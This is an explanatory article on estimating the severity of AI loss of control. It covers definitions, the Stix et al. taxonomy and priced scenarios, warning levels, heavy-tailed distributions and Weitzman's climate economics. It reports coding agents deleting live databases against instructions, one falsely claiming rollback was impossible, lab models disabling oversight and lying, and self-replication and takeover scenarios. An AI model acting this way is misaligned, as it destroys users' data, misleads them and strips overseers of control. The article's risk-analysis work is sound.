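# Why the severity of AI loss of control is hard to estimate

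## Loss of control and what a severity estimate is

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Researchers, governments and companies use the phrase for events ranging from an outage that an engineer repairs the same week to the extinction of humanity. The severity of a loss of control is the amount of harm that follows if it happens. Severity is separate from likelihood, though the word "risk" covers both.

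Two events mark out the range. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, with little human supervision.) Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change live systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly to change nothing, and afterwards it wrongly claimed that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly.

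In the other event, which is hypothetical, an AI system copies itself onto servers its developer does not own, and the copies keep running after the developer switches off the original. Nobody knows where all the copies are, and nobody can shut them down.

### Two consensus definitions

Whether both events count as loss of control depends on which of the many definitions is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. They singled out two because large groups of governments, companies and researchers had shaped them.

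One definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which they cited in its 2025 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the next edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary has a slightly different condition, "no clear path to regaining control". The difference matters when everybody knows how to regain control but doing so would cause terrible damage, for instance by switching off a large share of the world's data centres. That case fits the first wording but arguably not the glossary's.

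The other definition comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool companies can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". This definition includes no condition about regaining control.

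The system that nobody can shut down meets both definitions. The deleted database falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because a single rollback repaired the damage and people could still stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues treat such present-day unintended behaviour separately, as a problem of reliability.

The Code is harder to apply. Its wording alone covers an agent that deletes a database after repeated instructions to leave it alone, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. But that wording appears in a list of *systemic* risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The deletion of one company's database, soon restored, does not meet that standard. The most natural reading is that the Code covers this *type* of failure but does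 not treat this instance as the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Code lists difficulty of reversal only as a contributing characteristic of systemic risks, so a systemic risk need not be hard to reverse.

Some definitions are even broader or narrower. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any scenario in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers the database deletion. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists and other experts, describes systems outside anyone's control "posing catastrophic and existential risks". This last wording makes severity hard to estimate because it builds the answer into the definition. If only catastrophic cases count as loss of control, no evidence could show that loss of control is less than catastrophic.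 The condition that regaining control be extremely costly has a milder form of the same problem, since that cost is part of the harm.

### Active and passive loss of control

People can lose control of AI in two ways. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight by concealing what they are doing, disabling monitoring, or evading attempts to shut them down. Bengio and colleagues say this would require AI systems to have, all at once, the capabilities to defeat human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the access to do it. They also report small laboratory versions, in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about having done so.

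In *passive* loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems, come to rely on them, and end up unable to check the decisions or take them back, even though the systems never resist. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* lists over-trust, the complexity of the systems and competitive pressure as the reasons people give up control. Suppose that every bank in a country lets AI systems decide on loans, and that after ten years no bank employs anyone who could do the job or spot a bad pattern in the results. Each bank could still switch its system off, but then it could not lend money the next morning.

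The deleted database is not a clear example of either. The agent's false claim about the rollback could have delayed the repair. A system undermining human control might also cause such a delay, but an ordinary error can produce the same claim, so one such output does not show which it was.

The distinction matters for severity because an active loss of control happens at a roughly identifiable time, so an estimator can ask what harm followed. A passive one may have no such moment, which makes "the harm, given that it has happened" awkward even to state. This is partly why published work on severity leans towards the active kind. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and discuss similar passive ones under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues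 (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, do include gradual disempowerment among the pathways, alongside the rapid kind in which a system copies itself beyond its developer's control. Readers of a severity figure should check whether it includes the gradual pathways.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers have a standard way of taking a risk apart. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace it to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who treated risk as a set of triplets. Each triplet has a scenario (what can happen), a likelihood (how probable that is) and a consequence (how much harm it does):

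R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), (s₃, p₃, x₃), …}

For a company that uses a coding agent, s₁ might be "the agent deletes the live database and a rollback works", and s₂ might be "the agent deletes the live database and its backups". Each has its own probability p and harm x.

Safety standards commonly define risk more briefly, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. People often combine the two by multiplying, which loses information. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both come to $100, but a household can plan for the smaller loss and would be ruined by the larger one. The list of triplets preserves this difference because it records probability and severity separately.

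A severity estimate concerns the x column, together with how probability is shared out among the scenarios *once a loss of control has occurred*. If L stands for "a loss of control occurs" and H for the harm it causes, the average harm to expect from loss of control splits into two factors:

expected harm = P(L) × E[H | L]

P(L) is the probability of the event, and E[H | L] is the average harm given the event (the vertical bar reads "given"). Two people can agree on the product of these two numbers but disagree about both of them, if one thinks the event is likely and mild and the other thinks it is rare and terrible. The first would work on prevention, and the second on containment.

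### Severity as a distribution

Even if we assume that an event happens, the harm it causes can vary. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. As in Lemkin's case, the agent broke its instructions, which barred destructive commands that the user had not requested (Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). But this time the deletion also erased the recent backups, because the hosting company stored them on the same volume as the live data. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the newest usable copy was three months old and that the founder spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of those customers could not find records for people arriving to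 collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The same kind of act by the same kind of system left one owner with his data restored and another with a three-month gap. Much of the difference came from where the backups were, which is a fact about the AI's surroundings and not about the AI. An estimator who knows only that an agent has deleted a database therefore has to allow for both outcomes, and for worse ones. The result is a *severity distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible amount of harm, given that a loss of control has occurred. Stix and colleagues distinguish severity, which they assess by how many people an event affects and how badly, from *persistence*, which they define as how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way.

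A hypothetical set of 100 water leaks in flats can illustrate the terms used to describe a distribution. Ninety-nine of the leaks cost $200 each to repair. The other runs all weekend while the owner is away, goes through four floors, and costs $100,000.

- The **median** is the cost in the middle when all the leaks stand in order of size. Here it is $200, and it describes what a typical leak is like.
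- The **mean**, or average, is the total divided by the number of leaks: $119,800 / 100 = $1,198. No leak cost anything near that.
- The **variance** measures how far the costs spread around the mean. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is back in dollars. Here the standard deviation is about $9,930, more than eight times the mean.

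The one bad leak accounts for 83% of the total cost. If it had cost $1 million, the mean would have risen to $10,198 and the median would still be $200. A distribution has a **heavy tail** when rare, very large outcomes contribute much of the average. In real cases, losses larger than the worst on record are usually possible, but even rarer. Adult height doesn't have a heavy tail, so one very tall person hardly changes the average height of a hundred people.

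Heavy tails make experience misleading. In a city where one leak in a hundred costs $100,000, someone who has seen 50 leaks drawn at random has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never having seen one of the expensive ones. Someone who has seen none would estimate the average cost at $200, which fits all 50 observations but is too low by a factor of six. Touzet and colleagues list both heavy tails and sparse data among the conditions that AI risk models have to handle. Nobody can tell from a record with no extreme cases whether the harms from loss of control really have a heavy tail. It is reasonable to assume that they do, given the outcomes people describe.

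The choice of definition matters here too, because it determines which events are in the distribution. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 events in some decade fit a broad definition, that people repair 990 of them within days, and that one of the remaining ten ends in catastrophe. The probability that a loss of control turns catastrophic is then 1 in 1,000 under the broad definition, but 1 in 10 under a definition that includes only the ten events in which regaining control was extremely costly or impossible.

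### What the experts agree and disagree on

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and report that experts disagree about both. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible because they believe AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. They based this on evidence from before December 2025, which predates the incidents of 2026.

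Most of this disagreement is about P(L). If AI systems never acquire the capabilities, the event does not happen, so a person who believes that need not have a view on how bad it would have been. The argument from monitoring is partly about severity, because detecting the event after an hour rather than a year limits the harm. Monitoring that prevents the event lowers its probability instead. "Potentially extreme" describes the top end of the severity range. It is compatible with a distribution in which nearly all the probability is on small, repairable harms, and with one in which most of it is on disaster.

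A more definite estimate of severity would be useful to companies and governments as well as researchers. Under the EU's Code, companies are already expected to gauge the severity of this risk as well as its likelihood, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments lack a common framework for analysing the risk. The scenarios in the literature do not narrow the estimate by themselves. Stix and colleagues place them on a severity scale running from nothing to $555 trillion, and with a range that wide, a small change in the probability of the worst outcomes can affect the estimate more than everything known about the ordinary ones.

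## Listing the outcomes and choosing a unit of harm

Before anyone can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes of a loss of control, they need a list of outcomes and a unit for comparing them. Stix and colleagues collected scenarios from the literature, estimated the harm in dollars for as many as they could, and sorted those scenarios into classes. They also published their assumptions, so readers can check the estimates and see how much the results depend on the unit.

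### From 130 works to 12 prices

Stix and colleagues began by searching 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in detail how an outcome comes about. Both stories and arguments could qualify. For example, they accepted a 2025 paper in which Leonard Dung argues from five premises that AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100.

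They then kept only the scenarios about loss of control. They compared each scenario with four definitions, because most of the works don't use that term, and kept the forty that fitted at least one. Two were the consensus definitions from the EU's Code and the *International AI Safety Report*. The others came from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on research priorities in AI safety. Because one match was enough, a scenario only had to meet the broadest of the four.

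Twelve scenarios passed the final test, which required an outcome specific enough for its harm to be estimated. Stix and colleagues found existing estimates of the same or a similar event for six of them and did back-of-the-envelope calculations for the other six. The scores in the last column come from a formula explained below.

| Outcome | Price | Basis of the price | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
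| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | A value per life, averaged with the world's total wealth | 100 |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death | 96 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | First three years of the Great Depression | 90 |
| Pandemic that throws the world into chaos | $14.4 trillion | Estimates of the cost of COVID-19 | 89 |
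| AI security system paralyses US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | 89 |
| Military conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| Blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | Value of the undelivered electricity | 84 |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs | 66 |
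| AI system that copies itself and steals money | $3 billion | Amount stolen | 64 |

Stix and colleagues give the range in their text as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but the last two rows of their table are below $30 billion. One of these rows, the email scenario, gives a cost per year, while the other costs are totals. People take years to notice the problem in that scenario, and five years of it would cost $31.6 billion.

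### How they priced a blackout and an extinction

The blackout scenario comes from a 2025 essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Electricity companies hand control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance the grid, and some of them eventually block human intervention. To price this, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the US and the EU goes unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by the value of lost load, which is what customers lose when a megawatt-hour (MWh) doesn't arrive:

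- Low estimate: 82 million MWh × $10,000 = $820 billion
- High estimate: 246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion
- Average of the two: $2.26 trillion

(Their table prints the low estimate as $0.82 billion, a slip that does not affect the average.)

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are weak. The value of lost load applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours. A factory that loses one shift can catch up at the weekend, but one that has unreliable power for three months may lose its customers. The price also leaves out the public unrest in the story and China's threat to intervene. Stix and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, which seems right, but the calculation doesn't show whether the true figure would be twice as high or 20 times as high.

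One of the extinction scenarios is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which an AI system releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills everyone. Stix and colleagues averaged two estimates of the loss. One is $600 trillion, from a 2004 book by Richard Posner, who valued a human life at $50,000. The other is $487 trillion, the total wealth in the world, which would lose its value if nobody were left.

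Dividing Posner's $600 trillion by $50,000 per life gives 12 billion lives. For the larger pandemic, Stix and colleagues used a world population of about 8 billion, which would reduce Posner's figure to $400 trillion. But the population matters much less than the dollar value assigned to each life. At $5 million each, 8 billion lives come to $40,000 trillion. The $487 trillion is the value of what people own and doesn't include the value of their lives.

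Stix and colleagues drew 50% confidence intervals around the prices on their graph, using the t-distribution (a standard method for small samples). With only two estimates, such an interval runs exactly from one to the other, so the bar for extinction runs from $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The bar shows only the gap between two chosen methods and leaves out the far larger uncertainty about what a life is worth.

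### The logarithmic scale and the three classes

To fit all the scenarios on one graph, Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in harm adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $1 scores 0, $1,000 scores 20, and $1 million scores 41. This makes large differences look small. The pandemic that kills about a third of humanity scores less than five points below extinction, the same gap as between a theft of $3 billion and one of $13.6 billion.

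They also drew a line at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which set thresholds for events of national importance. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure the threshold was $100 million in direct losses, and for cyberattacks on data it was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher one and adjusted it for inflation. The line separates the lower two of their three classes:

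- **Deviation** is an event below the line that people can easily contain, such as the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage but is possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this class.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The four extinction scenarios are in this class.

None of the scenarios with a cost estimate falls below the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" shouldn't cover Deviation. That is a reasonable claim about how researchers use the term, but the scenarios are weak evidence about severity, because few people would write a detailed one about losing a database that somebody restores the same day.

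The taxonomy's middle class, Bounded, is too wide for most estimates. It covers losses that differ by a factor of almost 400,000, so a bank theft of $3 billion falls in the same class as the deaths of more than two billion people. A severity distribution needs outcome classes, which are groups of outcomes of similar size, so anyone building one from this taxonomy would have to split Bounded several times. Stix and colleagues expect further research to do this, and they warn that none of their boundaries is exact. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and says its purpose is to give policymakers a vocabulary.

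### The scenarios that got no price

A third of the 12 priced scenarios end in extinction. Stix and colleagues listed scenarios that people have written about and did not estimate their likelihoods, so this share is not the probability that a loss of control would end in extinction. The scenarios come from only eight works, and half come from just two of those works.

The share of scenarios that end in extinction also depends on the 28 without a price. If none of them ends in extinction, the share among all 40 is 10%. If all of them do, it is 80%. The 28 may well differ from the 12, because a scenario was easier to price if it resembled something economists had already studied, such as a pandemic or a depression. Stix and colleagues also say they declined to price some scenarios because the uncertainty was too large for a single figure to be meaningful. That rule is sensible for making a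 graph, but it removes the scenarios with the widest range of possible harm.

Extinction is an exception, because its harm is easy to estimate even without a precedent. Everybody dies and all wealth loses its value, so the estimate needs no assumptions about who is affected or for how long. A scenario in which half of humanity survives under the rule of AI systems would be much harder to estimate. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have distorted their results.

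Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment (the loss of people's power over their own future), but two of their four extinction scenarios quote passages about it. Dung writes about permanent disempowerment and considers extinction its most likely form. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, calls extinction "one salient route" to it. Stix and colleagues gave both scenarios the full figure for extinction, so they have no separate figure for an outcome in which people survive without power. They list how to quantify that outcome as an open problem.

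The scenarios also rarely include information on how hard the harm would be to stop, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, which are supposed to be separate axes. Every point therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. They argue that harm which takes longer to stop generally costs more, and cite evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. That holds on average, with clear exceptions. An AI system could wipe every hospital record in a country overnight and then stop, which would be severe but not persistent. Harm could also persist without being severe, for example if a system copied itself across the internet and used a little of other people's computing power for ten years. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a topic for future research.

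A rival taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first sorts events by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible, then divides the costly ones into adversarial and accidental. Its severity classes are independent of both divisions. This is better for estimation because an event can be classed as both large and quick to stop.

### Warning levels

Another way to avoid putting a price on everything is to rank situations. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, did this for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They borrowed a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a serious threat in advance and then watch for them. Their seven signs include deception, resistance to being shut down, and acquiring resources without permission. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any of the signs. The five warning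 levels above it are roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** the signs appear only in research and controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in deployed systems, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** multiple incidents show a consistent pattern across different deployments.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more signs occur in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred.
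- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures don't work, and harm is occurring at scale.

The levels in the chart's "Severity Level" column mostly measure how widespread the signs are. Harm first becomes a criterion at Level 4, with no minimum amount. Thousands of deployed agents deceiving their users without causing any harm would fit Level 3. A single incident that caused $10 billion of damage is hard to place, because an isolated incident fits Level 2 but measurable harm fits Level 4. The levels are therefore more useful for deciding when to act than for estimating how bad the outcome would be.

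Unlike the dollar scale, the chart marks a point beyond which people can't restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the alarm may come late, because by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and AI systems can act faster than people can respond. They take no position on which level the world is at now.

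### Why ranking scores cannot be averaged

Rankings only put outcomes in order, but it is tempting to use them as measurements. Suppose a company scores incidents from 1 (trivial) to 10 (catastrophic). System A has had two incidents, scored 1 and 9, and System B has had two, both scored 6. The average is 5 for A and 6 for B, so B looks worse.

But a ranking only tells us that a 9 is worse than a 6, and a 6 worse than a 1. It doesn't tell us by how much. Here are two sets of losses that both fit the scores:

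| | Score 1 | Score 6 | Score 9 | Average loss, A | Average loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep losses | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | about $500 million | $1 million |
| Flat losses | $1,000 | $1 million | $1.1 million | about $550,000 | $1 million |

With the steep losses, A is 500 times worse than B, but with the flat losses, B is worse. Since the scores are identical in both rows, no calculation on the scores alone can show which system does more harm. Similarly, a government that finds one industry at warning Level 2 and another at Level 4 can't conclude that the economy is at Level 3.

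The 0–100 score from Stix and colleagues measures the size of a harm as well as its rank, because it can be converted back into dollars. But the scores have to be converted before they are averaged. An event with a 50% chance of costing $1 and a 50% chance of costing $550 trillion has an average score of 50, which corresponds to about $23 million, while its average cost is $275 trillion. Averaging the scores first greatly understates the worst case, which matters most when the distribution has a heavy tail.

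### Deaths and dollars

Deaths are the most straightforward unit. They mean the same thing in every country, whereas a measure based on lost output gives more weight to a blackout in a rich country than to the same blackout in a poor one. But a count of deaths leaves out all other harms, including illness and poverty. Stix and colleagues suggest a possible extension that gives each person a number between 0 and 1 for how badly the event affects their health. That would cover the email scenario, in which an estimated 2.74 million more Americans have an anxiety disorder and nobody dies.

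Dollars make it possible to add up losses of different kinds, but the price of an event can vary widely depending on what one counts. In the table above, the economic dislocation costs $16.7 trillion and the smaller pandemic $14.4 trillion, so the dislocation is worse in dollars. If the dislocation killed one million people and the pandemic killed 20 million (both numbers are invented), the pandemic would be 20 times worse in deaths.

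Even when every outcome is measured in dollars, the ranking can change with the method used to price them, so the figures are comparable only if they all use the same method. Stix and colleagues priced the smaller pandemic by its economic cost and the larger one at $50,000 per death. If they had used the second method for both, the smaller pandemic's 20 million deaths would have come to $1 trillion, and it would have ranked below the blackouts.

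### Irreversibility and loss of influence

A harm is irreversible if no one can ever undo it, even if someone can stop it from continuing. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down. For example, a vaccine can end a pandemic but can't bring back the dead. Irreversibility doesn't measure how large a harm is, because the loss of a family photograph and the loss of a civilisation are both irreversible. It works better as an extra column beside another unit.

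Deaths and dollars barely measure some of the outcomes people worry about most. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people stop earning wages, so they have less to spend and less power to shape what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that resist the change lose out to competitors that adopt AI.

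Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment, and GDP can grow in both. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through a basic income, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Suppose that world output is $111 trillion, all of it serving human purposes. In the relative version, output grows tenfold to $1,110 trillion and a tenth of it serves people. People have as much as before, but 90% of the economy is beyond their influence. In the absolute version, output doubles to $222 trillion and a tenth of it serves people, which leaves them 80% poorer. A severity estimate based on GDP would count both outcomes as large gains.

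Whether the relative version is a catastrophe depends on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about welfare could reply that nothing bad has happened yet, but would still have reason to worry that people without influence could not stop the relative version from becoming the absolute one.

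The gradual pathway also has no single event whose harm can be estimated. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A thousand disruptions of $1 billion each would cost $1 trillion, yet each would fall under the $1.4 billion line and count as a Deviation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the disruption slowed that progress, people might lose some influence and keep the rest, and the estimate would need to include a range of partial losses.

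### Lost future value

The last unit is the value of the future that an event prevents, and many writers put extinction in a separate category because of it. A pandemic that kills 2.8 billion people is about a third as bad as extinction if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. But if another 100 billion people would otherwise be born over the coming centuries, and the survivors of the pandemic would recover fully, then extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent 100 billion births. That total of 108 billion lives is almost 39 times the pandemic's toll. Permanent disempowerment could also rank near the top, depending on how good the lives of powerless people would be.

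This unit includes what the others miss, but the result depends almost entirely on assumptions that no evidence about AI can settle. People disagree about whether those who are never born count as victims. Economists also often give less weight to harm the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of a death today, so the distant future hardly affects the total. If the rate is zero, the distant future outweighs everything else.

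An estimator can start before settling these questions. In the triplets of scenario, likelihood and consequence, the consequence x can be a list: deaths, dollars, whether people can undo the harm, and how much influence they keep. Combining these into one number requires exchange rates, such as the $50,000 for a life. Anyone who publishes a single number should publish the rates with it.

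## Finding the number on which the estimate depends

An estimator who has listed the possible outcomes and assigned a severity to each still needs their probabilities, and collecting evidence about all of them could take years. A sensitivity analysis can show which evidence is worth collecting. The estimator changes one input at a time, recalculates the result, and notes how far it moves. Rough guesses are good enough for this, so it makes sense to do the analysis before collecting evidence.

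The quantity to recalculate is the mean harm given that a loss of control has occurred, which is a sum over the outcome classes:

E[H | L] = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ

Each h is the harm in one class, and each q is the probability that a loss of control ends in that class. The probabilities add up to 1. From here on, q without a number means the probability of the worst class.

### A calculation with two outcomes

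Suppose there are only two classes of loss of control. An ordinary one costs $30 billion and the worst kind costs $550 trillion, the ends of the range Stix and colleagues give in their text. The values of q below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, so the results are not estimates of the real risk.

mean = (1 − q) × $30 billion + q × $550 trillion

| q | Mean | Median | Worst class's share of the mean | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
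|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $85 billion | $30 billion | 65% | 65 |
| 1% | $5.5 trillion | $30 billion | 99.5% | 10 |
| 25% | $138 trillion | $30 billion | 99.98% | 1.7 |

The mean in the bottom row is about 1,600 times the mean in the top row, but the median stays the same and would not change until q reached 50%. Two people could therefore agree about what a typical loss of control looks like and still disagree about the average by that factor.

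The two classes contribute equally when q is about 1 in 18,000. Anyone who thinks ordinary events make up most of the expected harm has to believe q is lower than that.

Changing the ordinary harm has much less effect. At q = 1%, raising it tenfold to $300 billion increases the mean by only 5%, whereas raising q tenfold increases the mean almost tenfold, to $55 trillion. A careful study of what ordinary incidents cost would help an insurer but would hardly change this estimate.

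The price put on the worst class matters as much as q, because doubling either roughly doubles the mean. But that price depends mostly on the value of a life, which evidence about AI cannot settle. If the estimator counts deaths instead, the severity of the worst class is the number of people alive. An estimate of mean severity is therefore mostly an estimate of q, multiplied by a value judgement.

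Outcomes of intermediate severity can complicate this. If 5% of losses of control ended in a $120 trillion pandemic, such pandemics would contribute $6 trillion to the expected harm, slightly more than extinction contributes at q = 1%. The safest procedure is to multiply probability by harm for every class of outcome, then look for evidence about the classes with the largest products.

The standard deviation at q = 1% is about $55 trillion, or ten times the mean. It measures how much the possible outcomes differ, but is easy to mistake for uncertainty about the mean. Someone who knew that q was exactly 1% would know the mean exactly, but the standard deviation would still be $55 trillion.

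### Why typical cases do not determine q

Climate economists have argued about a similar problem for years. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) estimates that outcomes with a probability below 5% account for about half or more of the expected loss from climate change.

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability curves for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One is a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the other is a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail. Both give a 50% chance that climate sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. But the chance of 10°C or more is about 1 in 1.4 million on the normal curve and 1.4% on the Pareto curve, which is about 20,000 times as high.

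Similarly, two models of loss of control could fit every incident so far and still give values of q that differ by a factor of thousands.

### When there is no finite mean

In the two-class calculation the mean is always finite, because the worst harm has a price. Some distributions have no finite mean. In a simple Pareto distribution, the probability that the harm exceeds x is

P(harm > x) = x⁻ᵃ, for x ≥ 1

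where a is the tail exponent. If a = 1, then each time the harm doubles, the probability of exceeding it halves. Harms between 1 and 2 then add as much to the mean as harms between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, and so on forever, so the total is infinite. If a is larger than 1, each band adds less than the one before and the total is finite. The variance needs an exponent above 2.

An infinite mean can also arise when the harm itself seems well behaved. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how, and called the result the "dismal theorem". The basic version of the argument goes like this:

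1. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.
2. Future consumption is uncertain. Its logarithm follows some distribution, such as a normal one, but nobody knows how spread out that distribution is.
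3. People have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations. They start with a prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any data) that favours no particular scale.
4. The true spread may be much larger than the observations suggest. Averaging over all the spreads it might have turns the normal distribution into one with a heavy tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes it as thin as the normal distribution's.
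5. Towards the disastrous end of the distribution, the probability falls as a power of the size of the shock, but the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually wins, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite.

Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has now for a little more protection against disaster. Weitzman did not recommend that, and instead set a lower limit on consumption that depends on the value a society places on its own survival. He proved that the expected value of an extra future dollar grows without limit as the value placed on survival increases.

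In one of Weitzman's examples, the survival value is 1,000 times current consumption, η is 2, and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. The society would then pay 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If the survival value were 100 times consumption instead, it would pay 33%. Weitzman admitted that nobody knows what this value should be.

He also named "runaway computer systems" among about six possible disasters that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change, though he considered climate change the more serious worry.

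### The replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied in a 2011 symposium. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus agreed that extreme events need careful analysis but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

In an earlier draft of *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected to the formula for the value of an extra dollar. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however unlikely the impact is, even if the probability is 1 in 10²⁰. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

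Nordhaus also pointed out that a heavy tail produces an infinite result only if it is heavy relative to people's aversion to risk. To see how heavy real tails are, he collected data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. From these data and a second dataset, he estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, which give a finite result when η = 2.

This is reasonable evidence about economic disasters like those that have already happened. It is weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, such as a loss of control that struck everywhere at once, because when each of those countries collapsed, most of the world kept working and could trade with it or send aid.

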